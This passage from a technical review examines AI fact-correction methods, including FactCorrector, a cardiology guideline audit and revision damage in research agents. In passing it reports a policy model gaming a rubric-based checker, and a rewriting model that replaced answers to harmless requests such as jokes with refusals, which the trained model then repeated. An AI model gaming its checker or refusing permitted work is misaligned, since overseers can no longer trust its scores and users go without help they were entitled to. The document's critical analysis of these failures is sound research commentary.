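*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) shows another danger of training on unchecked output. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer questions and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. In the paper's illustration, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back and gives the right final answer. Training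 then also makes the model more likely to produce the false statement about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded that statement. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. It rose by 0.17 points for false statements from questions the models never trained on.

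Retracting a statement made almost no difference to this effect. After the reward, the models also chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the correct answer. A second round of training did not generally erase the false statements. The probability of generating the false statements also rose, but multiple-choice questions can't measure how often a model would repeat an error in ordinary writing.

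Evidence Rewrite trains the model to imitate finished answers, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, it seems reasonable to infer that training answers should leave out a false statement, as Evidence Rewrite tries to do, rather than state it and then correct it. FAVA's training outputs contain the false words next to their corrections, and Mishra and colleagues did not test whether the editor memorizes the false words.

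### When the checker's mistakes become training data

Becker and colleagues did not measure how often their checker was wrong while it filtered the training answers, or how its mistakes affected the trained model. The likely scale can be estimated with the error rates of Factcheck-GPT, which caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 29% of true ones. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false:

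- false claims kept: 300 × 0.20 = 60
- true claims kept: 700 × 0.71 = 497
- share of the kept claims that are false: 60 ÷ 557 ≈ 11%

Filtering would reduce the share of false claims from 30% to 11%, but it would also discard 203 true claims. The rewriting model would receive the 60 remaining false claims introduced by the words "The following claims are factually correct", and the base model would train on each resulting answer five times. A rewriting system that makes the same mistake damages one answer, while a trained model might repeat it to many users or generalise from it, though this is an inference.

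The pattern of a checker's mistakes probably matters as much as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, mainly in reinforcement learning. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger did more lasting harm, sometimes even when they were rare at first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with GPT-4o-mini, the checker that Evidence Rewrite uses. During training, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the model rose sharply, while those from a panel of stronger checkers rose much less and then levelled off.

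Evidence Rewrite should be less exposed to this problem, because the base model writes its drafts before training and can't adapt them to the checker. But a checker with a consistent bias could still fill the training data with one kind of claim. Becker and colleagues noticed in their tests that the checker tends to accept generic claims, such as "she has released several albums", even when the person described is fictitious. Their example comes from a model's description of Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. If the checker also accepted such claims while filtering training answers, the model might learn to write vaguely.

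GPT-4o-mini both filtered the training answers for Evidence Rewrite and judged the finished models, so the results could also hide its mistakes. If it missed a type of error while filtering, it could count the same type as supported while judging. The two steps used different prompts and, for WildHalu, different evidence, but any such bias would make Evidence Rewrite look better than it is.

Recall Rewrite provides some direct evidence that mistakes in rewriting can spread. Its rewriting model, GPT-5 mini, replaced 302 training answers with refusals, including seven in which no claim had failed the check. In one prompt, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten pizza. GPT-5 mini replaced the correct human answer, "No", with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." It also refused requests such as "Tell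 me a funny joke!" that the original answers had fulfilled.

The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The model given standard training refused none of them in this way. Becker and colleagues could link these refusals to the training data because they had kept the original answers and a record of every removed claim, which they have published for Recall Rewrite. A user who asks the finished model for a joke sees the refusal but not these records.

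## FactCorrector weighs conflicting evidence before rewriting

Passages from a trusted source can contradict each other, especially when the source is the whole web. One page may give the area of the Pacific Ocean as 155 million square kilometres and another as 168 million. RARR processes pages one at a time, so an edit based on the second can undo an edit based on the first. The 2025 survey *Conflicts in Texts* lists systems that can reconcile such contradictions as a direction for future work. FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues at IBM Research released in January 2026, attempts this by considering all the passages relevant to a claim together and calculating how likely the claim is to be true before rewriting.

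### A graph of claims and passages

The calculation comes from a checker that Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues introduced in *FactReasoner* (2025). It treats each claim and passage as a true-or-false variable. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, which reflects no prior assumption about the answer. A passage from a reliable source starts near 1, such as 0.99, and one from a less reliable source can start lower. A language model then compares passages with claims and adds a link wherever it finds support or contradiction. The link's strength is the probability the model gave that verdict.

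Suppose a passage supports a claim with strength p. If the passage is true, FactCorrector multiplies the weight for the claim being true by p and the weight for it being false by 1 − p. A contradiction swaps these two factors. If the passage is false, FactCorrector multiplies both weights by p, which favours neither.

In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage supports a claim with strength 0.8 and another contradicts it with strength 0.9. Both passages start at 0.99.

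| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of the claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supporting passage | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| Contradicting passage | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900 |
| Product | 0.0432 | 0.0927 |

probability that the claim is true = 0.0432 ÷ (0.0432 + 0.0927) ≈ 0.32

The claim is therefore probably false. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage, which contradicts the second but neither supports nor contradicts the claim itself. This weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

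The numbers are less objective than they look. A link's strength reflects how clearly a passage seems to support or contradict the claim, not whether the passage is right. If the two links in the example were equally strong, the result would be exactly 0.5, and additional passages could then break the tie. A second supporting page with strength 0.8 would raise the claim from 0.32 to 0.64, even if its writer had only reworded the first page. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages but would probably not remove a paraphrase. The starting values matter just as much. If the contradicting passage started at 0.5 instead of 0.99, the claim would come out at 0.68.

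Marinescu and colleagues tested the checker on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had already labelled each claim. With Llama 3.1 70B and evidence from Wikipedia, its F1 for recognising supported claims was 0.71 when each claim had only the passages found for it, and 0.83 when each claim had all the passages found for the biography. Adding links between passages, the feature that rescued the claim in the example, left F1 at 0.83 because most of the links recorded that two passages agreed. So the improvement came from sharing evidence between claims, and the test shows little about how well the graph resolves real conflicts.

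When claims share evidence, an answer with 15 claims and three different passages for each needs up to 15 × 45 = 675 comparisons, while a simpler checker needs about 15 verdicts. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues count only comparisons between claims and passages, so their figure for FactCorrector seems to leave out the links between passages.

### From probabilities to a new answer

FactCorrector first measures the draft's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. If precision falls below a chosen threshold, the correction loop begins.

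1. FactReasoner splits the answer into claims, retrieves passages from Google and builds the graph.
2. It labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and undetermined if it is exactly 0.5, as happens when no passage has a link to it.
3. The editor, a language model, receives the question, the draft, and the false and undetermined claims. With each false claim come all the passages linked to it, for and against.
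4. FactReasoner scores the new version. If factual precision has risen, the new version replaces the old one and the loop can start again. Otherwise FactCorrector keeps the old version and stops.

Under its instructions, the editor must not use its own knowledge and must reflect the evidence as a whole, even if the resulting answer is contradictory. In one worked example, a passage states that George has three siblings and then names four. The sample answer is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." This is an honest way to handle a conflict that the evidence can't settle, and it brings the rewritten text closer to what a citing system offers because the reader learns that there is a disagreement. The editor must remove undetermined claims, however, unless the passages retrieved for the question settle them.

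The editor receives the claims that passed only as part of the draft, which it is instructed not to copy. It gets neither a separate list of those claims nor the evidence for them, so the rewrite seems at risk of losing correct parts of the answer.

### Results against CRITIC and RAC

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with two earlier methods and a simpler baseline. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model criticises its own answer with the help of outside tools, such as a search engine, and revises it over several rounds. RAC, from Li and Flanigan, corrects an answer claim by claim. In the baseline, a model was given the draft, the draft's unverified claims and the passages found for the question, and was asked for a corrected answer in one step.

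Three of the test sets contained long answers: 183 ChatGPT biographies, 200 answers by Llama 3.3 70B to questions from Reddit's AskHistorians forum, and 200 answers from VELI5, a collection that the researchers built themselves. They ran every method with four open models and reported the relative gain in factual precision:

relative gain = 2 × (after − before) ÷ (after + before)

A rise from 70% to 86%, for instance, is a relative gain of about 0.2. The table averages the gains over the four models.

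| Test set | CRITIC | RAC | One-step prompt with passages | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Biographies | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AskHistorians | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

FactCorrector clearly beat CRITIC, but its lead over RAC was limited to VELI5. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that FactCorrector "consistently and significantly outperforms all baselines", but their significance tests don't support that claim. Of the twelve comparisons with RAC, only four had a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, and three of those were on VELI5. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, RAC did much better on AskHistorians. On biographies, the one-step prompt did about as well as the whole graph.

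AskHistorians is still a useful test because the drafts were already good. With three of the four models, FactReasoner rated between 84% and 89% of their claims as supported. CRITIC made these answers worse on average, while FactCorrector left their scores mostly unchanged.

Part of the gain on VELI5 probably came from added text. With Mixtral 8x22B, the average answer grew from 8 claims to 15 under FactCorrector, but only to 10 under RAC. One draft contained the claim that a rainbow would not form if the sun's light were polarised. FactCorrector's version corrects this, then adds that the light of a rainbow is up to 94% polarised and explains how this happens inside a raindrop. Additions like these raise factual precision even if they correct no errors. For example, an answer with six supported claims and four unsupported ones scores 60%. Adding ten supported claims from the retrieved pages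 would raise the score to 80%, even if the four unsupported claims remained.

### True claims with evidence on both sides

The CONFLICTS set tests more directly how a system handles conflicting evidence. It contains 100 claims from Wikidata, each with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. The researchers assume the claims are true, so the right response is to change nothing. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether each "correction" still meant the same as the original.

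| Model running the method | CRITIC | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 41% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 77% | 60% |
| Granite 4.0 small | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 89% | 66% |
| Granite 4.0 tiny | 77% | 84% | 97% |

On average, RAC kept the meaning of 82% of the claims and FactCorrector kept the meaning of 78%. FactCorrector's result is disappointing for a method designed around conflicting evidence, but perhaps not surprising. With one passage on each side and equal trust in both, the graph can only favour whichever link the language model rated as stronger. Some of the changed claims may also be milder than outright errors, because the judge would have counted "either X or Y" as a change of meaning even if the editor was following its instructions. Even so, with Llama, FactCorrector altered 40 of 100 true statements.

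### What happened to individual claims

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also had people examine 30 corrected answers from VELI5. For each claim in the original answer, the annotators saw the question, both versions of the answer and the relevant evidence. They judged that FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims and failed to correct or wrongly corrected 26.4%. They also judged that it preserved only 60.9% of the correct claims, partly preserved another 9.2% and failed to preserve 27.7%.

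Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that the annotators were unpaid volunteers, and acknowledge that they did not report how they recruited them. The paper gives no rate of agreement between annotators. FactReasoner apparently classified the claims as correct or incorrect, so the figures describe what happened to the claims it accepted or flagged.

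The category "not preserved" covers both claims that were dropped and claims that were made false, so the 27.7% could include either. The difference matters a great deal, because dropping a claim only removes information, while making it false introduces an error that the reader has no reason to suspect. Applying the rates to an answer with 16 right and 4 wrong claims shows the scale.

| Original claims | Outcome | Rate | Expected number |
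|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong | Corrected | 67.4% | 2.7 |
| | Uncorrected or wrongly corrected | 26.4% | 1.1 |
| | Overcorrected or invalid | 6.2% | 0.2 |
| 16 right | Preserved | 60.9% | 9.7 |
| | Partly preserved | 9.2% | 1.5 |
| | Not preserved | 27.7% | 4.4 |
| | Invalid | 2.3% | 0.4 |

FactCorrector would repair about three errors and lose more than four correct claims. If it dropped the correct claims, factual precision would rise from 80% to about 93%, counting partly preserved claims as supported and ignoring the invalid and overcorrected ones. If it made them all false, precision would fall to about 72%. The loop's final check should catch many claims that the editor made false, but not those it dropped, because deletions can raise factual precision.

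These are rough estimates from 30 answers, and the results varied widely between answers. If losing a correct claim is as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, Zhang's formula for self-correction suggests that correction does more harm than good once more than 67.4 ÷ (67.4 + 27.7), or about 71%, of the claims are right. The threshold can therefore protect good drafts. When IBM used FactCorrector to build its training data, it corrected only answers that scored below 80%, so it would have left the answer with 16 right claims unchanged if the checker had scored it correctly.

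### A method scored by its own checker

The gains in factual precision have a more basic weakness because FactReasoner is used to choose which claims to change, decide whether to keep the new version, and calculate the reported score. The correction and scoring also use the same language model. If FactReasoner wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, FactCorrector leaves it in the answer and the final score counts it as correct.

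The acceptance rule adds to FactCorrector's advantage. FactCorrector discards any revision that FactReasoner, which is also the test's scorer, scores no higher than the draft, so its measured precision can hardly fall. CRITIC and RAC don't filter their output with that scorer. This filtering may explain much of FactCorrector's steadiness on AskHistorians.

FactReasoner appears too lenient when it uses Google results as evidence, as it did in the FactCorrector experiments. Human annotators found 62% of the claims in the labelled biographies supported. The version of FactReasoner that shares passages between claims reported a similar 60% to 63% with Wikipedia as evidence, but 77% to 81% with Google results, where the older FActScore method came closer to the human figure. Marinescu and colleagues attribute the higher figures to noisier web pages, which led the model to classify passages as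 supporting claims when they did not. Part of the gap may reflect real support, since the human labels were based on Wikipedia and the web supports some claims that Wikipedia omits.

The annotators found that most of the flagged errors had been corrected, which suggests that the improvements are real. But comparing FactCorrector with other methods requires a scorer that none of the methods used.

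### Reference answers from the same system

VELI5 contains 17,522 answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Half are the highest-voted human answers, and half are false answers that Mixtral wrote on request. In one false answer, Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews. Errors like this are probably easier to spot than the ones models make by accident.

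FactCorrector wrote the reference corrections for both halves. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call them "ground-truth corrections", although the human check covered only 30 of them and found that about a quarter of the flagged errors remained. The comparison with CRITIC and RAC did not use these references, so they can't have inflated those results. But they would distort a later test that scored new methods by similarity to the references, because a method would lose points for keeping a true claim that FactCorrector had dropped.

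IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B Factuality Correction LoRA*, a small add-on to an existing model, was trained on the references to write a correction in one step. It needs far less computation than the full loop, and its output scored well with FactReasoner on VELI5. It barely improved biographies, however, and on AskHistorians it made the answers of two of the four models noticeably worse. In its own description of the model, IBM reports a much better result for biographies, a rise from 0.73 to 0.95, also scored with FactReasoner. The two tests evidently differed in their set-up, perhaps in the evidence supplied.

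IBM warns that the add-on has no built-in safeguard to guarantee a sound correction. It recommends running the corrected text through Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate model that detects risky or unsupported output. This is sensible because the second model did not guide the rewriting, but it may still miss many errors. In IBM's test of the earlier version 3.2 on VELI5, the model ranked a faulty answer as riskier than a sound one only 72% of the time. A detector that looks for unsupported statements in the new text also cannot detect a true statement that the editor left out. Catching that would require comparing the new text with the claims that passed the first check.

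## A human audit of automatic corrections in cardiology

The gains reported for correction systems are often based on the checker's own verdicts, as FactCorrector's were. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) ran a check-and-rewrite system on questions about heart disease. They examined by hand all 606 claims that the checker flagged in the first drafts and found that fewer than half were real errors. They also tracked what the editor did to the flagged claims.

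### From cancer guidelines to heart guidelines

The design follows *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), a study of cancer care in which GPT-4o drafted answers from guidelines on prostate and breast cancer. The model then checked each claim against newly retrieved passages, marked it either true or false, and rewrote false claims for up to three rounds. Four physicians rated the results on 60 test questions. The study reports that up to 40% of answers improved and that the system detected 50% of hallucinations.

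Masimov and colleagues used four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), which contain many exact thresholds and graded recommendations. Of their 160 questions, 80 concern heart valve disease (the 2025 guideline), 50 the irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation (2024), 20 diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and 10 prevention (2021). A hundred questions describe patients based on published case reports, and the other 60 ask for facts. Baghirli, a practising internist, approved every question.

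The system has five stages.

1. GPT-5.4 answers from memory in six or seven sentences, under instructions not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which a general guideline can't settle.
3. For each remaining claim, a search finds the five most similar guideline passages. The researchers had checked the guideline tables and figures by hand against the originals.
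4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes through the check again, for up to three rounds.

Unlike the oncology system, which drafted its answers from retrieved passages, the model here drafts without them, so its answers contain its own errors for the checker to find.

The researchers tried four retrieval settings. One retrieved large passages, such as a whole table of recommendations. The other three retrieved small passages, such as a single recommendation, from all four guidelines, from the right guideline only, or from only the right section of that guideline. They ran each setting three times on each of the 160 questions, which gave 1,920 final answers.

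### More than half of the flags were not real errors

The audit sorted the flagged claims into four groups. If a claim was flagged in several runs or settings, the second column counts every flag and the last column counts the claim once.

| Human verdict on the flagged claim | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, contradicted by the guideline | 284 | 47% | 59 |
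| Checker's mistake, since the guideline agrees with the claim | 235 | 39% | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% | 18 |
| Follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% | 8 |

An evaluation that trusted the checker would have reported 606 detected errors, about twice the true number.

Most of the real errors were close to correct. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 had a wrong number and 14 had the wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. Nearly correct statements are hard to check because the checker must determine from five short passages whether a difference in wording or population matters.

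Other audits have found rates well above 47%. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that human reviewers upheld 188 of 200 refuted claims (94%) in memos about companies, but it has only unfilled placeholders for the corresponding results on accepted claims. Amatya and colleagues found a rate of 65%.

An audit can also change which checker looks best. *AtomCite* (2026) compares programs that check whether a cited page supports a claim. A checker that read only the page's extracted text seemed to beat one that looked at the page image when both were scored against automatic labels. Two people then labelled the cases without seeing the verdicts. Their labels showed that the text-only checker had wrongly flagged nearly half of the supported claims, and that the automatic labels contained the same mistakes.

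### One guideline, one version, one continent

The last two groups in the cardiology audit depend on which source the system trusts. The four guidelines did not directly contradict the 50 claims backed by another source. The checker's instructions say that silence is not contradiction, so it should have called these claims unverifiable instead of flagging them. The editor then weakened 11 of the 18 distinct claims. That is safe enough, but the reader gets a vaguer answer because the collection was too small.

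The checker may have done what its designers wanted with the 37 claims that followed another version. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of change that causes such conflicts. The 2024 guideline shortened the time limit for early cardioversion, a procedure to restore normal heart rhythm, from 48 to 24 hours after the episode begins. An answer of 48 hours is out of date for a patient today, but it may be the right standard for judging a decision made in 2022.

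Models give outdated answers fairly often. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between guideline versions. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less text about recent guidance. Checking answers against current guidelines is therefore useful, as long as somebody keeps the guideline collection up to date.

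Updating the collection may not be enough, because a new guideline can drop a recommendation without replacing it. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 European urology guideline removed its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. If the new text doesn't mention the drug, a checker that correctly distinguishes silence from contradiction will classify the old recommendation as unverifiable, and the recommendation will stay in the answer. A system would need to compare the old and new guidelines to detect the removal.

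Editing models also tend to apply an update only in part. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the updated text for each. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9%. Typical failures were omitting a condition or giving the wrong strength of recommendation.

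An editor could plausibly make this kind of mistake with the atrial fibrillation guideline. Its new score for stroke risk, CHA2DS2-VA, no longer includes a point for being female, so a 68-year-old woman with no other risk factors scores 1 instead of 2. Under the new guideline, anticoagulant drugs are recommended at a score of 2 but should only be considered at 1. If the editor updated the name of the score but kept the 2, the corrected answer would give her stronger advice than the guideline does.

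Even two current authorities can differ. An internist later reviewed claims that the cardiology checker had accepted, and marked two wrong because they put the threshold for an "atrial high-rate episode", a fast rhythm that a pacemaker detects, at 175 beats per minute. The questions asked about European guidance, and the ESC figure is 170. But *How should I treat patients with subclinical atrial fibrillation* (Kreimer, Mügge and Gotzmann, 2022) quotes an American Heart Association statement that puts the usual range at 175 to 220. A system that used that statement as its trusted source could have accepted the claims, or "corrected" 170 to 175. A citation that names the guideline and its year would at least show the reader which authority the number comes from.

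### What the editor did with right and wrong claims

The researchers followed each distinct claim to the final answers.

| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims wrongly flagged | Backed by another source | Another guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
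| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The editor fully repaired 38 of the 59 real errors (64%). It also turned 15 of the 75 claims that the checker had wrongly flagged into errors (20%) and weakened another 17. It created about two errors for every five it fully repaired. Those 15 new errors are clear cases of correction harm, because the claims were correct before the editor changed them.

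The prompts help to explain this. The editor's prompt lists each refuted claim with the checker's one-sentence reason and an instruction to fix that specific problem, but it apparently doesn't include the guideline passage. The editor therefore can't detect that the checker misread the passage, unless it happens to recall the guideline better. In 12 cases the claim still remained after editing.

The loop ended with no flags left in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the setting, after an average of 1.3 rounds. Masimov and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof that the answer is correct, because flags can also disappear when the editor makes a claim too vague to refute or when the checker misses a remaining error.

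Worse, the loop can stop because an edit introduced an error. Suppose the guideline and the draft both give a threshold of 50, but the checker misreads a passage about a different group of patients, for whom the threshold is 55. The editor changes the number to 55. If the checker makes the same mistake again, it will accept the claim, and the system will record a successful correction.

The checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, 27 of which were correct. The other 49 were errors: 26 original errors that the loop never resolved, 17 (35%) that rewriting had introduced, three version mismatches and three other new errors.

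Masimov and colleagues describe their study as the first in its line of work to measure the harm corrections cause. That is a little unfair to the oncology study, whose physicians recorded whether an answer had become worse. But the cardiology audit traces the harm to individual verdicts, and so attributes it more to the checker than to the editor.

### Running the check three times

The table shows how many of the 59 distinct errors the checker found in an average run, and how many it found in at least one of three runs.

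| Retrieval setting | Flags that were real errors | Errors found in one run (average) | Errors found in three runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Small passages | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small passages, right guideline | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small passages, right guideline and section | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Restricting the search to the right section gave the best result in every column, but the differences are small and some could be due to chance. This restriction requires knowing which section a question belongs to, which the researchers knew because they had written the questions from those sections.

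Pooling helps much more. A single run misses most of the errors, while three runs together find 71% to 80%. The runs behave almost like separate tosses of a coin. If each error had a 41.2% chance of detection in every run, three runs would find

1 − (1 − 0.412)³ ≈ 80%

which is what the best setting achieved.

These recall figures could be too low or too high. Each run seems to have started from a fresh draft, so an error may have gone unflagged only because GPT-5.4 had not made it that time. That makes the checker look worse than it is, and it also means that pooling three runs is not the same as checking one answer three times. The oncology study came closer to repeated checking by running each verdict again with the same model and prompt, and it found no benefit. True recall could also be lower than reported, because the 59 errors exclude any that the checker missed in every run.

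Pooling flags across all runs and settings also collects false alarms. Of the 160 distinct claims the checker flagged, 59 (37%) were real errors. Agreement between the four settings helps distinguish real errors from false alarms. Claims flagged by all four were real errors in 31 of 55 cases (56%), compared with 13 of 50 (26%) for claims flagged by only one.

Cost is hardly an obstacle. The whole project cost $51.82 in model fees. Checking and correcting one answer cost about 1.65 cents, so three runs cost about five cents. These figures don't include the time of the people who read the 606 flags.

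### Asking a second checker

Masimov and colleagues also gave the same claims and passages to GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the original checker. It classified all 606 flagged claims and a sample of 300 that the checker had labelled supported. Its verdicts matched the checker's on 383 of the flagged claims and 289 of the supported ones, or 74.2% of the 906 claims.

Two checkers will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

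kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this sample, the first checker flagged 66.9% of the claims and the second flagged 43.5%. If they had flagged claims independently, both would have flagged 0.669 × 0.435 = 29.1% of the claims and both would have accepted 0.331 × 0.565 = 18.7%, so they would have agreed on 47.8% by chance.

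kappa = (0.7417 − 0.4780) ÷ (1 − 0.4780) ≈ 0.505

By the usual convention this is moderate agreement. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. The four physicians in the oncology study all agreed in 85% of cases, yet their kappa was 0.16. Vladika and colleagues explain that almost every label was "correct", so chance would have produced most of that agreement.

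If the editor acted only on claims that both the first checker and a second one refuted, 383 flags would remain, of which 234 were real errors. This would raise the share of real errors among the flags from 47% to 61% and cut plainly mistaken flags from 235 to 113, but it would leave 50 real errors uncorrected.

In those 113 cases, both models refuted claims that the human audit found correct. The models may have misread the passages in the same way, since they were given the same ones and come from the same company. The audit could also be wrong. Baghirli confirmed the labels for real errors, but the paper describes no such check for the claims labelled as the checker's mistakes. Even if all 113 claims were wrong, only 66% of the flags would be real errors, which is too low to trust the checker without review.

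A second model can also find errors that the first checker accepted. Baghirli reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 it had not disputed. Disputed claims are therefore worth an expert's time, but rewriting them automatically is a poor choice because it would put eight correct claims at risk to fix three.

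### Did errors really fall tenfold?

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 real errors in the first drafts to 32 final answers with a genuine error, or 1.7% of the 1,920. But this compares flagged claims with answers, and the 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims. Counted by claim, errors fell from 284 to 49, a nearly sixfold reduction.

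A bigger problem is that both numbers leave out every error the checker accepted. The blind review gives an estimate of those. Weighted to match the sample of 300, in which the second checker had disputed 11 claims and left 289 undisputed, the error rate is

(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 3.2%

The system accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 were probably wrong. The review found only five errors, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963. Suppose rewriting left these claims unchanged.

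| Wrong claims | In the drafts | In the final answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Accepted by the checker (estimate) | 452 | 452 | none |
| Total | 736 | 501 | 32% |

On this estimate, the system removed about a third of the errors. The share removed is 62% at the low end of the interval and 19% at the high end. All three figures are well below the 90% that a tenfold reduction implies. The 1.7% figure is also a poor guide to how many final answers contain an error, since 452 accepted errors would amount to about one for every four answers.

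Even the count of 49 errors may be too low, because it includes only claims that the checker still refuted at the end and misses wrong rewrites that passed the check. Only 17 of the 49 errors came from correction, but the paper elsewhere mentions 44 instances of correction harm, so the checker may have accepted many of the other harmful corrections.

By the same figures, the checker wrongly refuted 235 of roughly 14,000 correct claims. This rate of less than 2% is far below Factcheck-GPT's on the older ChatGPT answers. But only about 5% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, and the checker caught perhaps two fifths of those, so it flagged nearly as many correct claims as wrong ones.

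The remaining errors are mostly small. All five in the blind review were near misses, such as a Class IIa recommendation ("should be considered") upgraded to Class I ("is recommended"). Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a simple program that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the passage. They think it would have caught four of the five errors.

Such a program would not help with claims about the individual patient. A claim such as "this patient meets the criteria for surgery" may matter more to a doctor than any threshold in the answer. In the 100 patient questions, the system labels such claims unverifiable without checking them. Neither the audit nor the blind review, which drew only on claims labelled supported, tested them.

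## Correcting long research reports and their references

The cardiology answers were six or seven sentences long. Deep research agents are programs that plan a series of web searches, read the results and write them up. Their reports run to several thousand words, which makes them harder to correct. A figure near the start may support a conclusion pages later, so fixing only the figure leaves the report inconsistent. This happened when RARR corrected a claim about a cartoon character's fingers but not the conclusion. An editor that rewrites the whole report to fix one sentence can also damage others. The references may be wrong too, which removes the evidence a checker would use.

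Some systems repair a little of the text around a correction. The system in *Wyvern* (2026) checks each paragraph's claims against the sources that paragraph cites. It revises imprecise claims, removes unsupported ones, and then adjusts the headings to match. It apparently has no step for revising conclusions elsewhere in the report that relied on a removed claim.

### One request, several damaged passages

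Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents damage their reports when revising them in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. They gave five agents 266 research questions, each with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover. After writing a first report, the agent received one of three messages: a request to add or correct one point, a request to change the format, or a bare instruction to reflect and revise. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the specific requests and judged which points each version covered. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its judgements and agreed with about 96%.

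A point counts as damaged if the new version covers it less fully than the old one. The results in the table are averages over the five agents.

| Message to the agent | Requests carried out | Previously covered points damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Add or correct one point | 92% | 31% |
| Change the format | 93% | 21% |
| Reflect and revise | No specific request | 13% |

An agent asked to cover one more point in a report that already covers ten usually does so, but damages about three of the original ten. Averaged over the three kinds of message, the damage ranged from 16% for the best agent to 28% for the worst.

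An agent can remove facts even when asked to revise only a report's style. One report said that the software company Palantir went public in 2020 through a direct listing, though it also loosely called this an IPO. When asked only to vary the report's sentence lengths, the agent dropped the closing paragraph and kept only the term "IPO", which is wrong.

Citations also got worse. After a request about one point, the OpenAI agent's reports averaged 11.4 claims that their cited pages supported, down from 20.6. When told to reflect, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations in 68% of cases.

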